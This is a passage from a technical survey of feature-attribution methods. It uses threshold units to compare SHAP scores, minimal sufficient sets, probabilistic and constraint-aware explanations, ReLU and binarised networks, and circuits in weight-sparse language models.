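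I1 at B is an irrelevant input with a nonzero score. Ranking a threshold unit's inputs by the size of their scores can also mislead. Suppose a unit has weights 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3, with the heavy input off and the three light ones on. The total is exactly 3, so the unit fires. The light inputs form the only minimal sufficient set, and switching off any one of them flips the decision. The heavy input is irrelevant, yet it ranks first because its score of −17/64 is larger in size than the 15/64 each light input gets.

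A relevant input of a threshold unit can't score zero if the inputs vary independently and can all take either value. Fixing the input at its present value always moves the expected output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged, so the changes cannot cancel out. For a score of zero, we need a model in which an input's effect can change direction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs:

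| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1), the value of x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, and changing x2 alone has no effect. But x1's SHAP value is 0 and x2's is 1/4. If we fix x1 first, the expected output rises from 3/4 to 1. If we fix x2 first, the expected output rises to 5/4, and fixing x1 then lowers it to 1. The two changes from fixing x1 cancel out, so its SHAP value is 0. The same authors also construct continuous models with misleading scores, so the problem is not limited to models with a few separate output values.

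Huang and Marques-Silva answer the objection that SHAP and relevance simply measure different things in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They point out that SHAP can give a score of zero to an input of the greatest importance. They add that their examples contradict a standard justification for SHAP scores, namely that an input with no influence on a prediction scores zero.

The objection is more convincing for a threshold unit, because "no influence" can mean two things. At B, I1 does nothing to guarantee the decision and cannot help to reverse it. But when the other inputs are open, having I1 on makes the unit much less likely to fire. The negative score correctly identifies I1 as an opposing input, which the minimal sets leave out.

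However, we can learn little about B in particular from the size of the score. When inputs are on half the time, changing an input changes only the sign of its own SHAP value, because the expected output with the input open is halfway between the expected outputs with it on and with it off. I1 therefore scores 19/96 at A and −19/96 at B, although it belongs to minimal sets of both kinds at A and to none at B.

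Two papers emphasise the choice of value function, the rule that gives each set of inputs a worth. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on this choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a separate disagreement about how to define the value function when inputs are correlated. One method varies the open inputs independently of the fixed ones, which may create combinations that never occur in practice. The other uses only the values that tend to accompany the fixed ones, which risks confusing association with causation. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent, as we assumed at B.

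Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue more broadly in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that different attribution methods give very different scores, so the methods cannot all capture the same idea of importance. They consider counterfactual explanations clearer because we know which question these answer.

Supporters of SHAP mostly appeal to its record in practice. A 2025 paper by He and Shaposhnik, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, credits SHAP with contributing to significant discoveries and notes that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, reports that different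 methods usually gave a coherent picture of a model, but its author admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Neither argument refutes the counterexamples, though both bear on how often such cases arise in real use. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) still called rigorous explanation with SHAP "a myth".

### Scores built from sufficient sets

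The critics blame SHAP's value function, not the Shapley value itself. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they propose a value function that gives a set of inputs the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are fixed one at a time, an input's score is then the share of orders in which fixing it makes the fixed set sufficient, so irrelevant inputs always score zero. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, a tool that estimates these scores from randomly chosen orders.

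For a threshold unit, the new scores are the Shapley–Shubik indices of a vote among the supporting inputs. At A, all four inputs are supporting, so I1 to I4 score 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, as in the earlier table. At B, I2, I3 and I4 score 1/3 each, and at C = (1,0,0,1), I1 and I3 score 1/2 each. Létoffé and colleagues describe computing the scores exactly as an open problem in general, but fast exact methods already exist for weighted votes with small whole-number weights.

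Testing sufficiency is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP can use a sample of cases instead. A set of inputs passes if every sampled case with the same values for those inputs gets the same prediction. This gives no guarantee about cases outside the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both tools. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top-ranked inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset with only four features, where even random rankings would overlap considerably. On the two datasets with logistic regression, the tested model closest to a threshold unit, the average was between 0.31 and 0.53. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools' results, which is consistent with the result for the digits but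 too strong for the smaller datasets.

Other scores count minimal sufficient sets directly. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, study three of them:

- The Holler–Packel index is the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain the input.
- The Deegan–Packel index counts the same sets but gives each a weight of 1 divided by its size.
- The Responsibility index, based on a measure of causal strength, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set.

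At A, where the minimal sufficient sets are {1,4}, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4}, the scores are:

| Score at A | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 19/96 | 11/96 | 11/96 | 19/96 |
| Shapley value for sufficiency | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Holler–Packel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deegan–Packel | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Only the Holler–Packel index fails to separate the two pairs. It has the same weakness in Biradar and colleagues' motivating example. A bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a high credit score, or has a large bank balance. If an applicant meets every condition, the index gives age, purpose, credit score and balance a value of 1 each, because each appears in one minimal set. The Deegan–Packel and Responsibility indices both give the credit score 1 and age 1/2, because the credit score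 is sufficient alone and age is sufficient only together with the purpose.

Biradar and colleagues also tested their scores on models manipulated to hide a bias from SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method. They report that their scores could identify biases that those methods missed.

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) shows that scores of this kind can also put inputs in an unsatisfactory order. This can happen even in a threshold unit. Suppose one input has weight 3, four others have weight 1, the threshold is 3 and every input is on. The heavy input is sufficient alone and belongs to no other minimal sufficient set, while each light input belongs to three minimal sufficient sets, each containing three inputs. The Holler–Packel index therefore gives the heavy input 1 and each light input 3. The Deegan–Packel index gives every input 1, but adding a fifth light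 input would raise each light input's score to 2. The Shapley–Shubik index for the original five inputs is 3/5 for the heavy input and 1/10 for each light one.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025), which mainly concerns database queries, proposes a wider family of scores as a remedy for SHAP's theoretical drawbacks. Each score adds up a weight for every minimal set containing the input. If these weights are positive and depend only on the size of the set, adding enough light inputs again puts the heavy input last, because the number of minimal sets containing each light input keeps growing. The Responsibility index avoids this by using only the smallest set containing each input, so it still gives the heavy input 1 and each light input 1/3.

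## Can the sets be smaller if rare or impossible inputs are ignored?

At B = (1,0,1,1), the only minimal sufficient set is {2,3,4}. If we hold only I3 and I4 on, the unit fires for three of the four completions but does not fire at (1,1,1,1), where the total is 2. I2 is in the set only to exclude that pattern. If the pattern almost never occurs, or cannot occur, I2 seems unnecessary.

A sufficient set has to guarantee the decision for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never appear in practice, so it can be larger than necessary. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) raises this as a general objection to guaranteed explanations. We can make the set smaller by tolerating a few exceptions or by ignoring combinations that we know to be impossible.

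### Allowing exceptions

A set of inputs is δ-sufficient if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the inputs in the set keep their present values and the others are filled in at random. For now, we assume that each of the other inputs is on with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. When δ = 1, the δ-sufficient sets are the ordinary sufficient sets.

| Input | Nothing held | Best single input | Best pair | Best three |
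|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | I1 or I4, 5/8 | {1,4}, 1 | |
| B | 3/8 | I4, 5/8 | {3,4} and two others, 3/4 | {2,3,4}, 1 |
| C | 5/8 | I1, 7/8 | {1,3}, 1 | |

At C = (1,0,0,1), I1 alone keeps the unit silent for seven of the eight completions, so anyone who accepts 7/8 can drop I3.

The reduction can be much larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with 1,000 inputs, all on, and a threshold of 1,250. The first input has weight 1,000 and the other 999 have weight 1. The others total only 999, so a guaranteed set needs the first input plus 250 of the others, or 251 inputs in all. If we hold only the first input, the unit fires whenever at least 250 of the others are on. When those are set at random, 499.5 are on on average, so the first input alone is sufficient with probability above 0.999999. In fact, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random sums, puts the chance of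 failure below 1 in 10^54.

Adding an input to a δ-sufficient set can make it stop being δ-sufficient, which never happens with a sufficient set. At B, holding I4 alone preserves the decision with probability 5/8. If we also hold I1 on, as it is at B, the probability drops to 1/4.

### Which inputs to hold

For guaranteed sets, the greedy method takes the heaviest supporting inputs first. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the same order works here. They rank inputs by the signed score described earlier, which is negative for opposing inputs. For every k, the k highest-scoring inputs give a probability at least as high as any other k inputs do.

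Their example has weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, a threshold of 5 and the input (1,0,0,1,1). The total is 6, so the unit fires. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Inputs held | Score of the last one added | Probability of firing |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |

The next best pair, {1,4}, gives a probability of only 5/8. Pairing input 1 with input 2, which counts against the decision, lowers the probability from 1/2 to 3/8.

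This order is right because holding a larger supporting input in place of a smaller one cannot lower the probability. Suppose a set holds a supporting input worth 3 votes and leaves open one worth 5. Together they supply 8 votes or 3, each half the time. If the set instead holds the 5 and leaves the 3 open, they supply 8 or 5, so one case is unchanged and the other improves. Opposing inputs come last, when the supporting inputs already guarantee the decision.

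### How many inputs to hold

Finding exactly how far down the sorted list to go is hard. For a firing decision, the empty set is δ-sufficient exactly when the unit fires on at least a share δ of all patterns. A fast method for finding the smallest set could therefore also be used to count the firing patterns, which is #P-hard.

If the weights are small whole numbers, the table of running totals gives the probabilities exactly. Otherwise we can estimate them by filling in the open inputs at random many times and counting how often the decision survives. A small error matters only if the true probability is very close to δ, because the estimate can then fall on the wrong side. Subercaseaux and colleagues get around this by moving the target slightly:

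1. Draw a number δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Sort the inputs by score.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest k for which the top k inputs have an estimated probability of at least δ*.
4. Return those k inputs, together with δ*.

The binary search compares δ* with only a few probabilities, and a random δ* is unlikely to be very close to any of them. With probability at least 1 − γ, the search returns a smallest δ*-sufficient set. For n inputs, the running time grows roughly as n/(ε²γ²).

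In the five-input example, let δ be 0.9 and ε be 0.05. Then δ* falls below 7/8 a quarter of the time, and the answer is {1,3}. Otherwise it is {1,3,4}, so two runs can give explanations of different lengths. A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can instead draw δ* from between δ and δ + ε.

The paper assumes that users care more about the size of the set than about a small change in δ. That is usually reasonable, but it also proves that a modest increase in δ can multiply the size of the smallest set by almost √n. For instance, take one input of weight 5,000, 10,000 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 10,000, with every input on. Fixing the heavy input alone preserves the decision with probability just over 1/2. Reaching 0.9 requires fixing about 127 light inputs as well, and certainty requires 5,000.

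The paper reports no experiments, but it describes the computation as already heavy for 500 inputs with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. At those values, its formula requires more than a hundred million samples at each step of the binary search.

### The assumed distribution

The strong result in the 1,000-input example depends on how we fill in the light inputs, even when the weights and the input stay the same. If each light input is on only one time in five, about 200 of them are on in a typical completion, and the unit fires in fewer than one in 10,000 completions when only the first input is fixed. If each is on half the time but all 999 switch together, the unit fires with probability exactly 1/2.

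The sorting rule also depends on the distribution. Suppose every input of the four-input unit is on 90% of the time. At A = (0,0,1,1), I4 has the highest score, but holding it on gives a probability of only 0.18, while holding I1 off gives 0.91. Fixing I4 gains little because it would probably have been on anyway. Holding I1 off helps more because I1 would probably have been on and lowered the total by 4.

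Subercaseaux and colleagues say that their ordering result also covers inputs that all have the same chance of being on. This example shows that the claim fails when the weights have mixed signs. The swap argument needs every input to have the same chance of taking its *favourable* value. When each input has a 90% chance of being on, the chance of a favourable value is 0.9 for I4 but 0.1 for I1. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for independent inputs with unequal probabilities.

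They do prove a weaker result for that case. If the inputs are independent, holding one more supporting input fixed never lowers the probability, whatever the individual probabilities are. So if we can't remove any single input from a set and keep it δ-sufficient, we can't remove a group of inputs either. This means we can reach a minimal set by removing inputs one at a time, although it may not be the smallest possible.

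Even the first of these facts can fail when inputs are correlated. Suppose I1 and I2 almost always have the same value as I4, while I3 varies independently. With nothing held, the unit fires about a quarter of the time, when I3 is on and the other three are off. Holding I4, the heaviest supporting input, at A makes the decision less likely. With I4 on, I1 and I2 are almost certainly on too, so the total is −1 or 2 and the unit almost never fires.

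We can also consider only patterns close to the one we are explaining. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* by letting each input keep its present value with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, the four-input unit fires on about 96% of patterns drawn around A with no inputs held fixed. The empty set is then 0.95-sufficient, but we learn from it only that most nearby patterns get the same decision. Around B, the figure is 75%.

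Their theorems are about explaining an arbitrary model, rather than a threshold unit in particular, by a weighted sum with at most k nonzero weights. The sum must equal the model's output at the chosen input. The "relevance error" measures how much the model's output varies among inputs that have the same weighted sum as the chosen one. For ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, they prove that deciding whether any such sum has a low enough relevance error is hard for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine a search with a count.

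Koriche and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the relevance error that makes approximation possible. The relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the "fidelity error", which is the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output and can be estimated by sampling. Both errors use the same scale, and σ sets how close the sampled patterns stay to the chosen input. With five weights (k = 5), the factor is 32 for uniform inputs (σ = 0) but only 1.9 at σ = 2, where each input keeps its value with probability 0.88. In their experiments, both algorithms had consistently lower relevance error than LIME.

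### Averaging over all decisions

The drop from 5/8 to 1/4 at B shows that holding more inputs can make one particular decision less certain. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that this cannot happen on average. Pick a pattern at random, hold some of its inputs, refill the others, and check whether the output is the same. For the four-input unit with uniform inputs, the average probability of agreement is:

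| Inputs held | Average probability |
|---|---|
| none | 17/32 |
| I4 | 21/32 |
| I1, I4 | 26/32 |
| I1, I3, I4 | 28/32 |
| all | 1 |

Holding another input never lowers the average, whatever the distribution. If the inputs are independent, the average is also supermodular, meaning an input adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. Single decisions lack this property even with uniform inputs. At A, adding I3 to {1} raises the probability from 5/8 to 3/4, but adding it to {1,4} leaves the probability unchanged.

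Because the average never falls, removing inputs one at a time always ends at a minimal set. When the distribution is a finite dataset, this procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a threshold unit. Finding a minimal δ-sufficient set for a single decision of a neural network or tree ensemble is NP-hard, even on a finite dataset. Bassan and colleagues leave open whether linear models allow sharper results.

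The easier problem is a different question, though. I1 and I4 are the most informative pair across all sixteen patterns, but holding them at their values in B gives a probability of only 1/4.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

If we know that some patterns cannot occur, we can drop them without choosing any probabilities. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require a set to fix the decision only for completions that obey the known constraints. Suppose I1 and I4 stand for the two possible answers to one question, so exactly one of them is on. At A, {1,4} then shrinks to {4}, because I4 being on means that I1 is off. It can also shrink to {1}, because I1 being off means that I4 is on.

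To explain a firing decision, Gorji and Rubin treat the unit as if it also fired on every impossible pattern. They then look for the ordinary minimal sufficient sets of this altered function, which existing programs can find. Every sufficient set for the original unit contains a minimal one for the altered function, so the shortest explanation never gets longer. Treating the unit as silent on impossible patterns would have the opposite effect, because a sufficient set would then also have to rule out all of them.

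Flip sets change in the other direction. Under the same constraint, I1 and I4 can only switch together, so the five minimal flip sets at A reduce to {1,4}. This is still the minimal hitting set of {1} and {4}.

Constraints can also make the greedy method return a larger set than necessary. Suppose instead that I1 and I2 must be off whenever I3 is on. At A, I3 alone is now sufficient. It contributes 3 votes and, by forcing I1 and I2 off, guarantees their 4 and 2 votes, which meets the quota of 9. Greedy selection takes I4 first because it has the largest weight, then I1, and returns {1,4}. Pruning this set afterwards doesn't help, because neither input can be removed. An input's weight no longer measures how much of the gap it closes, because holding it can also fix other inputs.

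Categories are easy to handle. If exactly one input in each group is on, we can treat the group as a single input with several values and rank the groups by how much of the gap each one closes. With arbitrary logical constraints, even checking whether a set is sufficient becomes hard, because finding a permitted completion that reverses the decision can be as hard as 3-SAT.

Gorji and Rubin tried the idea on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injury, trained on data from 6,945 patients. Its inputs included several categorical variables, such as age group. For one patient with a favourable prediction, the tree's branch has five conditions, but four are sufficient. These are that the patient is not in age group 6, is not in age group 7, and has particular motor and pupil categories. Under the constraint that every patient has exactly one age group, "age group 1" could replace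 the two negative conditions. The resulting explanation is shorter but covers fewer patients, and Gorji and Rubin keep both.

Their other test used a classifier for the outcome of noughts and crosses. One winning board for X had 8 minimal explanations without constraints, 11 with the constraint that no square can hold both marks, and 46 when the players also had to alternate. One of the 46 lists three empty squares and an O in a corner. It includes no X, but if the game is finished, X must have won, because the board is not full and O cannot have completed a line.

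### Where constraints come from, and what they cost

Yu and colleagues' program learns constraints from a dataset by searching for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". In their example, a classifier predicts from census records whether a person earns at least $50,000. One explanation needs education, marital status, occupation and relationship to guarantee the prediction, but the rule about husbands makes marital status redundant. The program also reports which rules it used, so a reader can reject an explanation based on a rule that holds in the dataset only by coincidence and may fail for the next person.

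*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that constraints can bring irrelevant inputs into an explanation. Suppose a unit fires exactly when I1 is off and gives I2 a weight of zero. If I1 can be on only when I2 is on, then at (0,0) the set {2} is minimal and sufficient, because I1 must be off whenever I2 is off. This explanation is logically correct, but the unit ignores I2, so no minimal set would include it without the constraint.

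The number of such sets can be very large. Suppose a unit copies input 21, and input 21 is on exactly when at least ten of the other twenty inputs are on. When all 21 inputs are on, {21} is a minimal sufficient set, and so is any set of ten of the other inputs, which adds 184,756 more.

Cooper and Amgoud remove the surplus by comparing coverage. They discard a sufficient set if another one applies to all the same permitted patterns and more, which leaves only {21} here and {1} in the two-input example. This makes checking harder for classifiers in general. Testing whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, while testing whether a sufficient set has the widest coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and researchers believe Π₂ᵖ is a larger class than coNP.

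They also consider checking only the patterns in a dataset, as nuSHAP can. With m patterns and n inputs, finding a minimal set then takes time on the order of mn², even for a model we can only query. But explanations of opposite decisions can then contradict each other. A classifier might label a mouse a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. If the dataset contains no platypus, both explanations pass the check, although a platypus satisfies both.

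## Does the analysis carry over to units inside trained networks?

The inputs of the four-input unit are 0 or 1, and we can set each of them freely. A unit inside a trained network usually gets its inputs from other units. These inputs are often graded, they depend on one another, and we may not know what they represent.

### Graded outputs

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. With the weights of the four-input unit and a bias of −3, a ReLU outputs 5 at A = (0,0,1,1), 1 at B = (1,0,1,1) and 0 at C = (1,0,0,1).

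We can still explain such a unit if we choose a level and ask why the output reached it. For any level above zero, this is an ordinary threshold test with the same weights and a threshold raised by that level. The answer at A depends on the level:

| Question at A | Sum needed | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output at least 1? | 4 | {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} | {4}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
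| Is the output at least 3? | 6 | {1,3,4} | {1}, {3}, {4} |
| Is the output at least 5? | 8 | {1,2,3,4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

The first row also applies to the question "is the output above zero?" because the sums are whole numbers. Its sets differ from the original ones because a sum of exactly 3 makes the threshold unit fire but gives a ReLU output of 0.

A unit whose output takes only two values needs no chosen level. Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, study when units with 0/1 inputs have such outputs. A ReLU with no bias and two different positive weights takes at least three values, because it outputs 0 when every input is off and outputs either of those weights when only that weight's input is on. If the weights of a ReLU with n inputs and no bias are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, it takes three or more values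 with probability at least 1 − (n + 2)/2^n. For ten inputs, this lower bound is about 98.8%.

Li and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on the full truth tables of logical formulas. The networks reproduced the whole table in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases, but only about 10% of the units in the first hidden layer, and 20% of all hidden units, took at most two values, including any units whose output never changed. Li and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether such networks reason logically. That seems too strong, because a later unit can apply its own threshold to a graded value and still give the right answer. But describing most of these hidden units as simply on or off would lose information.

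### Activations with no upper limit

The test for inputs that range between two bounds also works for real-valued activations, but a ReLU's output has no fixed upper bound. Suppose each input of the four-input unit can take any value from 0 upwards. If we don't fix I1, which has a weight of −4, it can grow large enough to stop the unit from firing, whatever the values of the other inputs. A sufficient set for firing must therefore include every inhibitory input.

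At A, the minimal sufficient sets become {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}. At B, we need all four inputs. These include I1, an opposing input that would not be in any minimal sufficient set if the inputs were 0 or 1.

One remedy is to use the largest activation found in a dataset as the upper bound, but the guarantee then fails for any input that exceeds it. Another is to consider only inputs within a chosen distance of the current one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls a set that preserves the decision for all inputs within that distance a "robust" sufficient reason. A "baseline" sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision when the other inputs take one fixed set of values, and a "probabilistic" one preserves it with high probability.

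### Patterns that no input can produce

Consider a network of three threshold units. The first two read the original inputs, and the third reads the first two:

- P is the four-input unit.
- Q fires if I1 + I2 ≥ 2, so it needs both inhibitory inputs on.
- R fires if P + Q ≥ 1, so it needs at least one of P and Q.

P and Q never fire together, because P's sum is at most 2 when I1 and I2 are on. R can therefore receive only three of the four possible input patterns.

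Suppose R's threshold were 2 instead of 1. At B, P fires and Q is silent, so R would be silent and, judging by its weights, {Q} would be a flip set. But no input to the network can switch Q on while P stays on. This version of R never fires, although we could not tell that from its weights alone.

Inputs to a larger layer can sometimes produce only a tiny share of its on/off patterns. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) treats each ReLU as on or off and divides the input space into cells, one for each on/off pattern. Each unit's boundary is flat, and some cells lie entirely outside the range of permitted inputs. For example, if 20 ReLUs take the same two real-valued inputs, their boundaries are 20 lines in a plane. These lines create at most 211 regions, so at least 99.9% of the 1,048,576 on/off patterns cannot occur.

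These limits act like the constraints on impossible inputs discussed earlier, except that nobody has written them down. If we ignore them, sufficient sets may be larger than necessary, and the changes in a flip set may be impossible to make. For a single layer with real-valued inputs, we can use linear programming to check whether any input produces a given pattern, but the same problem is NP-complete when the inputs are 0/1.

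### Composing sets layer by layer

To explain R in terms of the original inputs, we can first find a sufficient set among P and Q, then replace each member with a sufficient set of its own. With R's threshold back at 1, this gives the following at B:

| What we explain at B | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|
| R, from P and Q | {P} | {P} |
| P, from the inputs | {2,3,4} | {2}, {3}, {4} |
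| R, from the inputs | {3,4} | {3}, {4} |

The composed set {2,3,4} is sufficient for the whole network because holding these inputs keeps P on, which in turn keeps R on. The same argument works for any number of layers, as long as we find a sufficient set for every unit we hold and combine all the inputs these sets contain.

The composed set is not minimal, though. If I3 and I4 are on, P fires unless I1 and I2 are both on, and in that case Q fires. R fires either way, so we can leave I2 free. The composed set includes I2 because we analyzed P separately from Q.

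Composing flip sets can give a wrong answer. Switching I2 on at B turns P off, which would silence R if nothing else changed. But I2 also makes Q fire, so R keeps firing. We have to run the whole network to check a composed flip set, but a composed sufficient set needs no further check.

### How hard whole networks are

We could avoid the extra inputs by analysing the network as one function, but then we could no longer use the method of taking the heaviest inputs first. Barceló and colleagues' hardness results for multilayer networks, given earlier, assume 0/1 inputs. Bassan and colleagues extend them to ReLU networks with any discrete or continuous inputs. Finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for the baseline version, Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the robust version, and NP^PP-hard for the probabilistic version.

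Finding a set only somewhat larger than the smallest is still hard in the worst case. For n inputs, guaranteeing a robust set within a factor of almost √n of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. For baseline and probabilistic sets, guaranteeing even a factor of almost n is NP-hard, although returning every input achieves a factor of n whenever the smallest set is not empty.

The same authors also point out that testing a set by holding some pixels of an image and replacing the others can create an unnatural mixture, and a network's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to real images. They therefore train networks to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction. During training, they replace the inputs outside the proposed set and penalise both a changed prediction and a large set. This exposes the network to mixed inputs and encourages sufficiency, but training alone does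 not prove that any particular set is sufficient.

### Networks built from Boolean units

Some networks satisfy the assumptions by design. Binarised networks restrict their weights, activations or both to two values. If both are −1 or +1, every unit is a threshold unit with weights of equal size, and the analysis of each unit is exact.

The explanations can still be very long, as they were for the unit with 784 equal weights. They can be short only if most inputs have no effect.

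In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) train networks in which every input and output is −1 or +1 from the start, and a unit fires if its weighted sum is positive. They contrast this with ordinary quantised training, which rounds values mainly to reduce the computing resources needed to run a network and still relies on gradients. They also impose a wide margin on each unit. For a unit with m inputs, they scale the weights so that their squares sum to m, and require the weighted sum to be at least √(m/σ) away from zero on every training example, where σ is a number the user chooses.

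This limits the number of inputs that can affect the unit to σ. Suppose n inputs can affect it and the smallest of their weights has size v. We can set all the other weights to zero, since rescaling the rest only widens the margin. Because the input with the smallest weight can change the output, some setting of the other inputs puts their weighted sum less than v from zero. Adding or subtracting v then gives a total within v of zero, so the margin is at most v. The n squared weights sum to at least n·v², so v is at most √(m/n). The required margin of √(m/σ) is therefore possible only if n ≤ σ.

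With σ = 3, a unit can only copy one input or take a majority vote of three. It can also use a constant as one of the three inputs, which turns the majority vote into AND or OR. All of these are M-of-N rules, so we can read off their minimal sets as before.

With σ = 9, nearly all the possible units still have weights of equal size. Elser and Lal list one exception, with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1. They seem to omit another, with one weight of 2 and five of 1, whose squares add up to 9. The four-input unit does not qualify, because the weights in its smallest form, including the constant, have sizes 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 11. A network trained with σ = 9 would have to use several units to compute the same function.

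The training method uses no gradients. It gives every training example its own copy of the network's weights and activations, then repeatedly adjusts the copies so that each unit obeys its threshold rule and all the copies agree. The authors tried it on six kinds of task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 2-bit numbers | exact, with 9 AND and OR gates; an exhaustive search found a circuit with 8 |
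| Compress and restore 8, 16 or 32 random bit patterns | exact, with strictly binary codes |
| Represent 1,024 images of the digit 4 by 16 prototypes | 81.0% of pixels correct, against 82.6% for a clustering method |
| Classify digits in 8 × 8 greyscale images | a wide margin generalised better than a narrow one, although no exact solution existed |
| Reconstruct random five-layer circuits on 32 bits | test accuracy approached 100% with 256 or more examples |
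| Predict a cellular automaton one step ahead | 96 examples appeared to be enough |

On the random circuits, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent showed no sign of reaching 100%. On the automaton, gradient descent with a penalty that favours sparse weights also reached 100% for one step, but had difficulty fitting even the training data for two steps.

Elser and Lal judged the networks by accuracy and by following the large weights, but did not test sets of hidden units directly. In the automaton, for example, they traced one output back to exactly three neighbouring cells, through gates that matched the true rule.

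The limit on relevant inputs holds only if every pattern of a unit's relevant inputs occurs during training. In higher layers, two units may always have the same value, and the weight that a third unit would give to one of them can be split between both. Suppose a unit fires if ½·a + ½·a′ + b ≥ 2, with 0/1 inputs, and a′ always equals a. Based on the weights alone, {a, a′, b} is the only sufficient set for firing, but {a, b} is enough in the network. Elser and Lal did find more varied weights in higher layers than in the first. They leave language modelling for future work.

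Li and colleagues instead train each unit to be one of the 16 two-input logic gates, so every unit has at most two output values. This network reproduced 97.1% of the truth tables exactly, slightly fewer than the ReLU networks. Two of the gates, exclusive-or and its negation, are not threshold functions, but we can still find their minimal sets by checking the four rows of each gate's truth table.

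### Reading units in language models

Large language models do not meet these conditions, but researchers can make their units easier to read by removing most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

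Some units in these models have a clear meaning. One model's task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its neurons is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects quotation marks. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

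Gao and colleagues tested sufficiency on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next words or symbols. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 or below, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while every other node was frozen at its average value. These sets were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar overall ability. When they instead froze only the nodes in the set, performance dropped severely.

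Both tests use one replacement value for each node, which is much weaker than requiring the decision to hold for every combination of values the replaced nodes could take. If we hold only I4 at B in the four-input unit and replace the other inputs with an average value of ½, the sum is −2 − 1 + 1.5 + 5 = 3.5. The unit fires, so {4} passes, although only {2,3,4} guarantees the decision.

A replication described in the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows that this weakness matters in practice. Its author confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also looked for a circuit that would perform a nonsense task. After a sentence opening with a man's name, the model had to continue with "is", and after a woman's name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun.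 (The replication mostly replaced the other nodes with zero, which gave smaller circuits than using averages.)

Some nodes also changed roles once the others were gone. One node responded to women's names in the reduced model but to men's names in the full model. In another test, the author searched for a circuit 100 times using sentences with one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model handled 81% of those cases correctly. The author concludes that the search method is flawed, but does not reject sparse training. A commenter suggests replacing nodes at random or choosing the most damaging replacements. The second option is close to the worst-case test for a sufficient set.

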